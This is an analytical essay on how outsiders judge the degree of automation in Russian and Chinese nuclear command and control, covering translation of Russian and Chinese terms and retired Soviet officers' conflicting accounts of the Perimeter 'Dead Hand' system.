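# Judging Russian and Chinese nuclear automation from sparse and unreliable evidence

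## What has to be inferred, and why it is hard to observe

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, support a decision about how to answer it and carry a launch order to the weapons. Every state with nuclear weapons has such a system, and in the larger ones machines do part of the work. How much they do in Russia and China matters because a launch chain that a computer can complete alone carries different dangers from one that an officer can stop. Outsiders cannot inspect either country's system, so analysts work from retired officers' recollections, official statements, military journals, satellite photographs, Pentagon reports and a few leaked documents, and they reach different conclusions.

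States keep their NC3 secret because an adversary who had mapped it might be able to neutralise their whole nuclear force in a war, as Narang (2019) points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*. He adds that states almost never leave their peacetime arrangements, so much of what they would do in a war cannot be observed. In most cases, he writes, analysts simply infer the command arrangements from the state's broader nuclear strategy. This inference is shaky, because an analyst who concludes that a state must have automated its launch chain because its strategy calls for speed cannot then use the automation as evidence about the strategy.

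### Five steps from sensor to missile

A launch in response to an attack takes five steps: sensing, assessing the warning, deciding, transmitting the order and launching. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States instead uses three phases (assessing the situation, developing courses of action, directing the force), while Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions, including peacetime planning and maintaining the forces. The five-step version is useful because it separates the points at which a machine might replace a person.

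Russia is an unusually well-described real case, thanks largely to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) by Ryabikhin, a Moscow researcher who served in the Soviet air force. Satellites with infrared sensors first detect a missile as it rises. Radars around the edge of the country detect it about a minute later.

Computers must then work out whether the signals amount to an attack, and the Soviet designers wanted as little human involvement in this second step as possible. The original plan for the Oko warning satellites included a visual channel so that an operator could judge the picture, but the developers later dropped the channel. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept checking it, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion. The system now raises the threat level by itself. The operator reports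 this over a separate channel and can argue that the message is an error and should go no further.

People decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Three officials (the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff) each have a briefcase called Cheget, a portable terminal from which they can send a code permitting the weapons' use. The rocket forces transmit orders from a central command post in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow, which is in constant contact with the missile units. Ryabikhin also describes a newer generation of the command system, due to begin entering service after 2016, that can send orders straight to the launchers and would presumably bypass the posts in between. At the last step, either a crew carries out the order or the launcher accepts it and fires without a crew.

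Taken at face value, this chain has a nearly automatic second step and a human third step. But Ryabikhin also writes that operators can influence the warning system's results and that the whole process is impossible without human involvement, and he cites no document for the operator's role. So even a good account leaves it unclear whether an operator who objects can stop a warning or only comment on it.

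Researchers who study automation have long recognised that one step can be left to machines and the next kept for people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that engineers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They gave each class its own scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. The five steps of nuclear command fit this scheme closely, with the carrying-out split into transmission and launch. A step is automated when machines do part of the work and people still do the rest, and automatic when it completes without a person acting (Russian and Chinese have their own pairs of terms, which translators often blur). A state could let software judge the warning and still leave the decision to a president. It could also have officers judge the warning by eye and telephone, then hand transmission and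 launch to machines that need nobody at the silo. Calling either system "automated" as a whole would be true, but it would tell readers almost nothing about which steps still need a person.

None of this requires machine learning, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from data. A relay that closes when three conditions hold is automatic, and engineers could have built one in the 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) contrasts machine learning with older systems built on if/then rules written by people, and reports that the United States already uses rule-based systems to combine data for early warning. Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general who writes on military AI, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3.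 These statements are compatible only if Shanahan uses "AI" more narrowly than the report does. A reader who equated AI with automation would conclude from Shanahan's article that launch chains are manual, which he does not claim.

### Launching on warning, riding out, and deciding in advance

How much a state gains from automating a step depends on when it plans to fire. Launch on warning means launching after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. A state that rides out an attack absorbs the strike first and retaliates with whatever survives. According to Edelman's *The Three-Body Problem* (2026), Cold War strategists based their idea of a stable balance on forces that could ride out a first strike. Yet documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) record that American planners also wrote launch on warning, and the similar option of launch under attack, into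 the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A state can keep both options open, so evidence that it is able to launch on warning does not establish that its leader would.

The speed of launching on warning makes it both attractive and dangerous. Shanahan notes that it can compress the whole process into minutes. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the American version becomes an option when warning data give medium or high confidence of a threat, which falls short of certainty. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. A president who holds back during a false alarm has had a close call, while one who launches has started a nuclear war by mistake. A president who waits during a real attack may lose the ability to retaliate.

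It seems wrong to treat launch on warning as the automated posture and riding out as the human one. Launch on warning makes it valuable to assess and transmit quickly, but a living leader still decides, however hurriedly. Riding out removes the hurry, but the leader and the communication lines may not survive the first strike. Planners call an attack aimed at them decapitation. A state that fears it has a reason to prepare something that works when the leadership is gone, such as a backup transmitter, an automatic trigger, or orders issued beforehand.

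In pre-delegation, a leader gives subordinates advance authority to launch under stated conditions. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* takes its title from the American case. President Eisenhower's authorization of May 1957 allowed US commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was no time to get the president's decision. From Eisenhower's administration to Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. Pre-delegation resembles an automatic trigger in that the leader decides ahead of time, but a person still judges whether the conditions hold and may refuse.

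Pre-delegation must work when nobody can reach the leader, so the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid order, and no lock can require a code from the capital. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander could make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain. For this reason, Narang separates the ability to use a weapon from the authority to use it. The crew of a British missile submarine, for example, has all the information it needs to launch on board, whatever its orders are.

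### Four questions that run together

Claims about nuclear automation usually mix four questions: whether a system exists, what it can do, how it is configured today, and who has authority over it. Evidence that settles one question often leaves the other three open. Many alarming statements, and some reassuring ones, come from answering the easiest question and treating that as an answer to the hardest.

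In an invented example, two command posts, Northern and Southern, have the same antennas, computers and cables to a warning centre and a group of missile silos. Both run a program that checks incoming data against a list of conditions. When the conditions hold at Northern, the program lights a panel and does nothing more until the duty officer enters a code. At Southern, it transmits the launch order. The only difference is a software setting, so the two posts would look identical in satellite photographs and purchasing records. An engineer who had installed the equipment could truthfully say that either post was able to launch the missiles by itself.

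A retired officer from Northern might truthfully testify that a person always had to act, but the testimony would hold only for the years of that officer's service, since a technician could change the setting in an afternoon. If the high command planned to change it only in a crisis, an honest visitor in peacetime would find an officer at the panel in both places. The officer's presence also doesn't show who has authority over the launch. The president has it if the code comes from the president at the moment of decision, but the officer has pre-delegated authority if the code has been in the officer's safe since last year. An observer could not tell these two arrangements apart by looking at the building.

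A table of Russian forces in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists three Sirena-M launchers, deployed in 2022, with "Command and control module" in place of a warhead count. A note to the previous year's table, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), says that Sirena-M has no warheads and serves as a back-up transmitter of launch codes. It is a command missile, a rocket that broadcasts launch orders in flight to other missiles. These entries are fair evidence that the system exists and some evidence of what it can do. But a launcher count can't show how the system is configured, including whether a person or a program would fire it.

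In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) distinguish what China's nuclear forces can do from how they are configured. Launch on warning requires sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can fire at short notice, and command arrangements quick enough to connect the two. They find that China now has all three in rudimentary form, but that its military does not appear to have shifted to the posture.

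Authority is the hardest of the four to observe. Ryabikhin writes that permission to use Russian nuclear weapons takes codes from at least two of the three briefcases. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that an order from President Putin needs the co-signature of one of the other two holders. Read literally, Ryabikhin's account would allow the minister and the chief of staff to act together without the president, which the other account rules out. Neither account covers pre-delegation. The United States has declassified far more, yet the public does not know whether any of its pre-delegation provisions survive, according to Feaver and Geers, who report a plan to revoke some or all of them in 1976.

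### Russia, China and the evidence on each

Russia inherited a large Soviet system, with early-warning radars on duty from 1970, and retired insiders have talked about it. Much of what outsiders believe about Perimeter comes from them. Perimeter is a Soviet-built backup for sending launch orders after an attack on the leadership, and it is reportedly still in service. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the stockpile at about 4,400 warheads and describe the long-range missiles in silos and on submarines as ready to launch within minutes. The nuclear policy that Russia adopted in 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as one condition for possible nuclear use, which at least allows Russia to fire before the incoming missiles hit. Outsiders are losing some sources of information. Russia last supplied data under New START, its arms treaty with the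 United States, in September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russian commanders still give yearly interviews to state media, which sometimes include numbers.

China has a smaller force that is growing fast. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 620 warheads, most of them probably stored apart from their missiles, and count some 350 new silos. China is also launching warning satellites, and the Pentagon interprets the combination as a move towards what it calls an early-warning counterstrike. The Chinese government told a treaty conference in April 2026 that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert", that the Central Military Commission (the party body that commands the armed forces) raises the alert level when China faces a nuclear threat, and that a counterstrike follows an attack. Analysts have no body of insider testimony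 comparable to the Russian one, so they read what Chinese officers and engineers publish, as in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, and compare it with the hardware. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) observes that this opacity has led some US officials to worst-case assumptions, which are possible but not the most likely.

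The table below shows how each kind of evidence bears on the four questions. Its rows are less independent than they look. Kristensen and colleagues warn that government and private reports build on one another's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing, so several apparent confirmations can come from one source (circular reporting). They also note that American officials rarely publish evidence for their statements about China's forces, because doing so could expose how the United States obtained it.

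| Kind of evidence | Does it exist? | What can it do? | How is it configured today? | Who has authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired officers' testimony | Yes, for systems the witness worked on | Often, from memory | No, only as of the witness's last posting | In part, depending on rank |
| Official statements | Yes, when a government chooses to confirm it | Seldom in detail | General wording about alert | The formal rule, rarely any secret exception |
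| Military journals | Weakly, since authors also describe proposals | What officers want it to do | No | Views on who ought to decide |
| Textbooks and technical papers | Weakly | Methods under study | No | Doctrine at the date of writing |
| Satellite imagery | Yes, for large structures and vehicles | In part, from size and layout | Only where a change of alert moves something outdoors | No |
| Pentagon reports | Yes, usually without the underlying evidence | Yes, with the same limit | Sometimes, as a judgment | Sometimes, as a judgment |
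| Leaked, hacked and investigative documents | Yes, if genuine | Possibly in detail | As of the document's date | Only if they include orders or procedures |

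## "Automated" and "automatic" in Russian and Chinese military sources

Most of the testimony, journals and textbooks on these systems are in Russian or Chinese, and most people who debate them in English rely on translations. Both languages have vocabularies for computerised command that predate the current interest in AI, and neither matches English neatly. A translator who confuses two similar words can unknowingly give the impression that a launch chain has no duty officer.

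### The Soviet definition

Russian has separate adjectives for automatic (*avtomaticheskii*) and automated (*avtomatizirovannyi*), which English writers often use interchangeably. The Soviet state standard *GOST 34.003-90* (1990), a glossary that was compulsory in documents on information-processing systems, defines an automated system as personnel together with the equipment that automates their activity. That equipment includes everything in the system except the people, so a computer without a crew is only a component. An appendix distinguishes automated processes, which people and machines carry out jointly, from automatic processes, which run without human participation.

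The standard took effect on 1 January 1992, days after the Soviet Union dissolved. *GOST R 59792-2021* (2021), a Russian standard on testing automated systems, still takes its terms from it. But the older standard is mainly a civilian document, with a single military entry, and a retired colonel giving an interview does not have to follow its definitions.

Some military teaching uses the terms in the same way. In *Automated Systems of Control and Information Transmission*, a student paper from the military department of a Belarusian university, Isunov describes automated control systems as human-machine systems in which people at the upper levels make the final decisions. He describes an automatic system as one that follows a set program while a person watches without intervening. A student paper is not an authority on how any real system works, but it is fair evidence of what students in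 that tradition learn.

Older military usage distinguished the two terms less clearly. The General Staff Academy's *Dictionary of Basic Military Terms* (1965), which Canadian government translators put into English for a US Air Force series, describes an "automated radio system" as one whose basic processes run automatically, "without human intervention, but under human control". That is very close to what Isunov calls automatic. The entry on automated communication channels describes relay stations with no operators, which staff at the main stations monitor and switch remotely. An officer who learned these terms in the 1960s could therefore call a link automated even if most of its stations had no operators.

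Even the phrase "under human control" is ambiguous. The Russian word *kontrol'* usually means checking or monitoring, which is weaker than the English "control". The translated dictionary gives the original Russian only for its headwords, so a reader cannot tell whether the person in that definition controls the radio system or only monitors it.

### *Upravlenie*, ASU and ASBU

*Upravlenie*, the noun that usually follows "automated", is as hard to interpret as the adjective. It can mean the control of a valve, the command of a regiment or the management of a factory. The Soviet standard defines it as purposeful action that includes assessing a situation, choosing what to do and doing it. In a launch chain, that would cover everything after the sensors. In nearby entries of the 1965 dictionary, the translators render it as "command and control" for troops in general, "control" for air defence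 troops, and part of "fire control" for weapons.

Two Russian acronyms include the word "automated". An ASU (*avtomatizirovannaya sistema upravleniya*) is an automated control system of any kind, and the standard's examples are systems for running industrial processes and enterprises. An ASBU adds *boevoe* ("combat") and is an automated combat control or battle-management system. In the missile forces, the ASBU is the network that carries launch orders.

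McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, translate *upravlenie* as "command and control" and warn that many American and NATO terms do not quite fit Russian practice. In their account, which is mostly about conventional forces, Russian headquarters still worked on paper in the early 2000s, and automation meant digital communications and computers that would let commanders decide faster. The missile forces also use the adjective for ordinary equipment. A veterans' quarterly on rvsn.info (2026) reports that psychologists in the Novosibirsk missile formation assessed new conscripts with an "automated" testing kit, which does not imply that software assigns soldiers to launch crews.

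### How people drop out in English

According to Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015), a spokesman for Russia's Strategic Missile Forces said in May 2015 that a new "integrated automatic combat management system" would send orders to the launchers, bypassing intermediate links, even under nuclear attack and jamming. A reader who doesn't know Russian could reasonably think this system fires missiles on its own.

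Ten months later the Defence Ministry issued a very similar text. Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016) this time called the system an "integrated automated combat control system". Earlier English reports had also used "automated". *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to have new control system* (2013), which relays a report from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, has "automated command and control system", and TASS wrote of an "automated combat control system" in January 2014. The two Interfax texts overlap so much that they probably translate the same Russian phrase, one containing *avtomatizirovannaya*. If so, "automatic" came from a translator and is not evidence about Russian plans.

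The 2016 report says that commands will reach control points of various ranks "and immediately launch systems", where "launch" can be misread as a verb. The Russian word translated as "immediately" was probably *neposredstvenno*, which can also mean "directly". The report later describes the commands as reaching the launch systems "directly", which is almost certainly the intended sense.

Reference works can make matters worse. The online dictionary Multitran correctly gives *avtomatizirovannaya sistema* as the military translation of "automated system", but a user's note in the entry reverses the meanings of the English words. According to the note, "automatic" systems have people present and "automated" systems work without them. A translator who believed the note would choose the right English word and still tell a client that the system had no crew.

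People with specialist training also mistranslate the Russian word for "automated" as "automatic". *Reliability Estimation of Automatic System of Control over a Spacecraft Launching*, by Averianov of a Russian military space academy, has the word for "automated" in its Russian title. In the 1965 dictionary, the translators called an *avtomatizirovannaya* navigation system "automatic", although its definition allows for manual steering. These examples are too few to prove a general bias, but each makes the system look more independent than the Russian does.

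### One sentence in three translations

In late 2024 Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, sent an anniversary greeting that appeared in the veterans' quarterly on rvsn.info (2024). One sentence begins *Prodolzhayutsya raboty po sovershenstvovaniyu sistemy boevogo upravleniya*. The first part clearly means that work continues on improving a system, but the last two words, *boevogo upravleniya*, can be translated in at least three ways.

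| English version | What a reader is likely to picture |
|---|---|
| "Work continues on improving the system of battle command." | Commanders who decide and give orders, with better equipment |
| "Work continues on improving the battle-management system." | Staff officers at screens, with software sorting information and proposing options |
| "Work continues on improving the combat control system." | Equipment that regulates the weapons, perhaps with someone supervising |

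A competent translator could defend any of these, and the pictures on the right come entirely from the English. "Command and control system" is probably the safest choice because it implies the least. Karakaev did not use the word *avtomatizirovannaya* here. A translator who knows that it often belongs to the system's name might add "automated" to be helpful, and an editor might then shorten that to "automatic", which would attribute to the general something he never mentioned.

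In the same sentence, Karakaev adds that new mobile command posts are going on *boevoe dezhurstvo*, "combat duty". Russian officers use this phrase for equipment in service as well as for crews on shift, so it does not show how many people the new posts need.

### Russian words for when to fire

Russian terms for launch posture are more exact about timing. An *otvetnyi udar* is a retaliatory strike, usually launched after the enemy's strike has hit. An *uprezhdayushchii udar* is a pre-emptive strike. In an *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, literally a "retaliatory-meeting strike", a country launches its missiles while the enemy's are still in flight. *Vstrechnyi* means "oncoming", and Soviet tacticians also used it for the meeting engagement, in which two forces collide while both are moving.

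English writers usually translate the Russian term for a "retaliatory-meeting strike" as "launch on warning" or "launch under attack". Both are close, but each adds an idea that the Russian leaves out. "On warning" suggests that a sensor report is sufficient grounds for firing, while the Russian term specifies only when the missiles are launched, not how sure anyone must be or who or what gives the order. A Russian officer who calls for readiness to carry out such a strike is asking for speed, and automation is only one way to achieve it.

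### Chinese words for automation

Chinese has a comparable pair of terms. *Zidong* means "automatic". Adding *hua*, a suffix much like "-ization", gives *zidonghua*, "automation", which is also used as an adjective. Unlike the Soviet term's definition, the definition of *zidonghua* does not include personnel. The word can describe a factory line that runs by itself or an office that has bought computers (*bangong zidonghua*, "office automation").

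This matters most for *zhihui zidonghua*, "command automation". From about the 1980s into the 2000s, it was the ordinary term in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for computerised command and communications, roughly what Western armed forces called C3I and later C4ISR. The PLA University of Science and Technology in Nanjing had an Institute of Command Automation. Around 2010 the PLA largely replaced the term with *zhihui xinxi xitong*, "command information system", for much the same networks and computers. So if a 1998 article urges the missile forces to speed up command automation, its author probably wanted data links and computers at headquarters, though a literal English translation sounds like a proposal to automate the commander's decisions.

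*Zizhu* is the usual Chinese word for "autonomous", as in a drone that picks its own route. Its basic sense is being one's own master, and Chinese officials also use it for national self-reliance. *Zizhu chuangxin* means indigenous innovation. *Zizhu kekong*, literally "autonomous and controllable", is common in Chinese writing on technology procurement and means that the country owns and controls the technology and does not depend on foreign suppliers. A *zizhu* early-warning system may therefore be one that China built itself and that has as many operators as any other. Readers can tell which sense the author meant only from the surrounding text.

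*Zhinenghua*, which analysts translate as "intelligentization", is the newest and broadest of these words. PLA writers use it for the stage of military development that follows mechanization and informatization, in which AI spreads through the armed forces. It covers logistics, training, target recognition and advice to commanders. An author who wants *zhinenghua* in nuclear command may mean software that filters false alarms or software that recommends a response. The word does not show which one the author means, and it does not imply *zidong* launch.

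### What "early-warning counterstrike" leaves out

The Pentagon's phrase "early-warning counterstrike" translates *yujing fanji*, in which *yujing* means early warning and *fanji* means to strike back. The translation is accurate, but it fails to convey two things to English readers.

The Chinese phrase for "early warning counterstrike" shares the word *fanji* with *he fanji*, Chinese strategists' long-standing term for their planned retaliation, which translators often write as "nuclear counterattack". A Chinese reader sees a familiar idea, hitting back at someone who struck first, with early warning added. An English reader who meets "counterattack" in one document and "counterstrike" in another may think that the second names a new doctrine. The shared word also lets Chinese authors present the posture as consistent with the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A translator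 who writes "launch on warning" instead removes that connection.

Translation can also obscure an ambiguity about timing. Chinese can set two nouns side by side without stating how they relate, so *yujing fanji* could mean a counterstrike launched because of a warning, or one that warning makes possible by giving the forces time to prepare. The hyphenated English keeps some of this ambiguity but reads like the fixed name of a procedure. The Russian word *vstrechnyi* makes the timing explicit, but the Chinese compound has no equivalent. The Chinese government's April 2026 statement that a counterstrike follows an attack is also unclear about timing, because an attack might begin when the enemy's missiles leave their silos or when the warheads land. To find out what an author means by *yujing fanji*, a translator has to look for a sentence that gives the moment of launch.

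### What a translation can settle

Careful translation can establish what an author wrote, which is sometimes enough to dismiss a claim. For example, the 2015 Interfax report does not support the claim that Russia admitted its launch system is automatic. Translation can also identify details that appear in every version. In all the fuller English versions of the ministry's announcement, orders can go straight to the launchers. This describes how orders are transmitted, and the capability was not wholly new, since the Soviet Signal-A system could reportedly deliver orders to individual silos in the 1980s.

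Even a perfect translation of "automated" does not show how the system works, because the word describes the whole system and does not specify where people are involved. The Soviet standard defines a task within an automated system as a formalised set of *automatic* actions, so every automated system that performs such tasks has automatic parts.

The same limit applies to witnesses. In the dispute over whether Perimeter ever had an automatic trigger, a retired officer's choice between *avtomaticheskii* and *avtomatizirovannyi* is a clue to what he meant, but a weak one if he spoke loosely or learned the words before the standard existed. His account of what the crew had to do, and what would have happened if they had done nothing, is much better evidence.

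## Retired Soviet officers on Perimeter and the Dead Hand

Outsiders know about Perimeter's crew almost entirely from retired Soviet insiders who spoke as the Cold War ended and afterwards, and they disagree about whether a launch required a human decision. Some described a trigger that would launch the country's missiles without any human involvement. Others said the high command had rejected such a trigger, and a colonel who helped build Perimeter insisted that people in a bunker would decide whether to launch.

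### How BDM gathered the interviews

The largest collection of this testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment commissioned from the defence contractor BDM Federal. Its second volume consists of records of interviews that began in 1989. John Hines, a former US Army officer trained as a Soviet specialist, conducted most of them and also used them in his doctoral thesis. The volumes became public in 2009, when the National Security Archive posted them with an introduction, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

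The volume has records from seven Americans and from 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts, including a former chief of the General Staff, generals of the Strategic Missile Forces, missile designers and staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee. In his thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) explains that he asked everyone the same questions where he could, drew his witnesses from rival organisations and tried to see each of them alone. He went back to the best informed over several years. He tried to keep one witness's information out of another's interview, except in a follow-up or to provoke someone who would not talk. He also tried and failed to get into the Russian archives for the later Cold War, so he had few documents to check the interviews against.

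Hines admits that memory fades, that people remember selectively and in their own favour, and that a witness may never have had access to the facts. Hines and colleagues rank transcripts of tapes as their best records, followed by records written up from notes, and then summaries the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. Many witnesses disliked tape recorders, and interviewers sometimes had to let the people who had arranged an interview sit in on it.

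The checks on the testimony were weaker than this care suggests. Hines treats his own years in American intelligence analysis as one of the most important tests of what he heard, but he also counts being surprised by a witness as a form of validation. A witness could therefore gain credit either by confirming what Hines already believed or by upsetting it. Two of the main witnesses on the Dead Hand, Vitaly Kataev and Viktor Surikov, also helped to arrange interviews and advised Hines on how much weight to give the others. The study's sponsor, Andrew Marshall, had reservations too. According to Burr and Savranskaya, he noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report, and he doubted some of its findings on how far the arms industry drove the Soviet build-up. (The interviews also exposed errors in American estimates of Soviet intentions.)

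### Four accounts of the trigger

Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin had been first deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces for ten years, responsible for control systems. On 10 December 1992 Hines asked him about Presidential Directive 59, a Carter administration targeting policy that Soviet officials read as a plan to kill their leaders in a first strike. In the BDM record, Korobushin replies that the plan would have been futile. He said Russia had a system in place "right now" that would automatically launch every remaining missile, even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He called the system the Dead Hand and said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would set off several command missiles without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and was to be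 activated only in a crisis.

Mishulovich wrote this record from notes. The interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev took part.

Four days later Hines questioned Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's secret three-volume work on strategy, this time on tape. The transcript in Hines's thesis shows that Hines raised the subject of the Dead Hand himself, naming it and describing its sensors. Danilevich's first answer partly supports Korobushin. He said that after a massive hit, confirmed by seismic activity, a missile would go up and signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons. Hines remarked that someone had to push a button in the American equivalent, and Danilevich agreed, though it is unclear whether he meant the American system, the Soviet one or both.

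When Hines returned to automatic systems, Danilevich was much more negative. He said that such a system was dangerous because it could start a nuclear war by accident, and that the Soviet side had rejected the idea and had not developed it in practice. The transcriber could not make out what he first said about whether anyone was building it, and guessed "not being realized?" in brackets. This is a minor gap, because a sentence later he clearly says the idea was rejected. Reconciling that rejection with his earlier description is harder.

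Kataev, a senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department from 1967 to 1985, gave the most detailed account in a June 1993 interview. In the interview record, which is based on notes, he describes two ways to fire a command missile. In the first, the central command decides to launch but has too little time for the normal procedure. In the second, which he called the Dead Hand, a leader "unblocks" a mechanism that normally prevents firing, and control passes to automatic triggers on the individual command missiles. Each trigger fires its missile when sensors detect the light, seismic shock, radiation or change in atmospheric density from a nuclear strike. Kataev stressed that leaders would unblock the system only under extreme threat, expecting to be dead by the time the missiles flew.

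Hines cites Kataev, among others, for the claim that the automatic launch system was operational by the late 1970s. In the interview record, however, Hines asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and Kataev said they definitely were by the early 1980s. That answer supports a narrower claim, because command missiles could have been in service for years without an automatic trigger.

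Surikov, interviewed in September 1993, had been deputy director of TsNIIMash, the missile industry's main research institute. According to the notes in Hines and colleagues, he said he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger. His director and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, evidently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and the trigger "was never realized".

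If Surikov was right, Korobushin had told an American that Russia had a device that he himself had helped to stop. Akhromeev had killed himself in 1991, so nobody could ask him, and the BDM volume has no second interview in which Korobushin answers Surikov.

Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed command missiles by the mid-to-late 1970s. He thought TsNIIMash had probably designed the automatic trigger and possibly built a prototype, but that it was unclear whether anyone ever fully deployed and activated it. That seems a fair reading, but the two witnesses for the trigger and the two against it were not all independent, since Kataev was in the room when Korobushin described it. Hines himself brought up the name "Dead Hand" in all three later interviews, so everybody's use of it shows very little.

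Hines also asked another General Staff officer, Major General Yuri Kirshin, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would know more about nuclear doctrine. Kirshin chose Danilevich, because the missile forces did not see the most sensitive scenarios. Kirshin's answer is a reason to prefer Danilevich's account of when leaders planned to use nuclear weapons. It is a much weaker reason to prefer Danilevich's account of the equipment, since the general in charge of the missile forces' control systems ought to have known whether a trigger was connected to them.

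### Blair and the two flights of November 1984

Ten months after Korobushin's interview, Blair (1993) brought the subject to a wide audience with *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article. He wrote that a Soviet "doomsday machine" existed and was still on alert. Bruce Blair was a former American missile launch officer who had become a researcher at the Brookings Institution. His sources were unnamed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials who corroborated key details.

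In Blair's account, the General Staff activates the system by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allows the station to act on its own. When electronic devices there detect a loss of communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the equipment forms a launch order with the codes. It sends the order through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away, where command missiles record the instructions and launch automatically. They broadcast to the nuclear missiles below during a flight of about 30 minutes.

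In Blair's account, a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was "totally automated". He did not explain whether the team could refuse. His wording could describe officers who turn keys because a panel signals them to, or officers who first make up their own minds.

He also cited a physical event. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. By Blair's account, the launches were an exercise of the whole chain. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station, which sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test range. That missile, of the type NATO called SS-20, flew within radio range of the heavy SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. *The Dead Hand* (Smith,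 2009) gives the same launch sites and about the same interval, and adds that the West's satellites detected nothing exceptional. Smith's version may derive from Blair's, so it is safer to treat the two as one report.

The tracking data can show that two missiles flew from those places at those times, but not that the first ordered the second to fire. Blair must have learned that from his informants. By his numbers, if the command missile flew for 30 minutes, the SS-18 left its silo about ten minutes after that flight ended. A delay built into the test or a longer flight would explain the gap, but Blair mentions neither.

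Even if he was right in every detail, the exercise tested only how an order travels and how a silo responds. American sensors would have recorded the same two flights whether a person at the radio station decided to send the order or a circuit sent it.

### Yarynich and the people in the bunker

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build Perimeter, had served for 30 years in the missile forces and the General Staff. He gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson the clearest account of a human making the launch decision. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Perimeter lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. If its sensors then indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, it checked whether any communication links to the General Staff survived. If they did, and some time passed without further signs of attack, it shut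 down, because officials were presumed alive and able to give any launch order themselves. If no links survived, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Yarynich insisted that the people there "can" launch and asked Thompson to underline the word. He added that before 1985 Soviet designers had produced several systems that needed no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. His account of the rejection matches those of Surikov and Danilevich but not Korobushin's.

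Thompson's article can be quoted on both sides of the dispute, because Thompson also calls Perimeter a doomsday machine and writes that its purpose was to guarantee an automatic response. Within weeks, the blogger Sovietologist objected in *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), arguing that Perimeter only delegates launch authority to a hardened command centre and always leaves the decision to people.

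It is unclear how much protection those people would provide. According to Thompson, the person on duty might have been a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. He suggested to Yarynich that the officer would be alone underground, with every instrument indicating that the country had been destroyed, and that soldiers are trained to follow checklists. Yarynich said he could not say whether he himself would push the button. A crew can stop a launch based on faulty data only if they have some reason to doubt the data, and they would have few such reasons if the system had lost all its outside lines.

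Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, also told Thompson they thought Perimeter was meant to reduce the pressure to launch on warning. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Either a bunker crew or an automatic trigger could serve this purpose, so it isn't evidence of which one the designers chose.

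Zheleznyakov and Vitaly Tsygichko, a defence adviser, confirmed to Thompson that Perimeter existed. Vladimir Dvorkin, formerly of the missile forces, had Thompson shown out of the room almost as soon as Thompson raised it. Tsygichko and Dvorkin were both also BDM witnesses.

### The proposal of 1985

The best single piece of evidence on the automatic trigger is an internal Central Committee paper from 1985, rather than an interview. Podvig (2006) published part of it in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's department for military industry, wrote the paper. He lists ways to make the Soviet strategic forces more effective and complains that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate the system in a crisis and notify the adversary.

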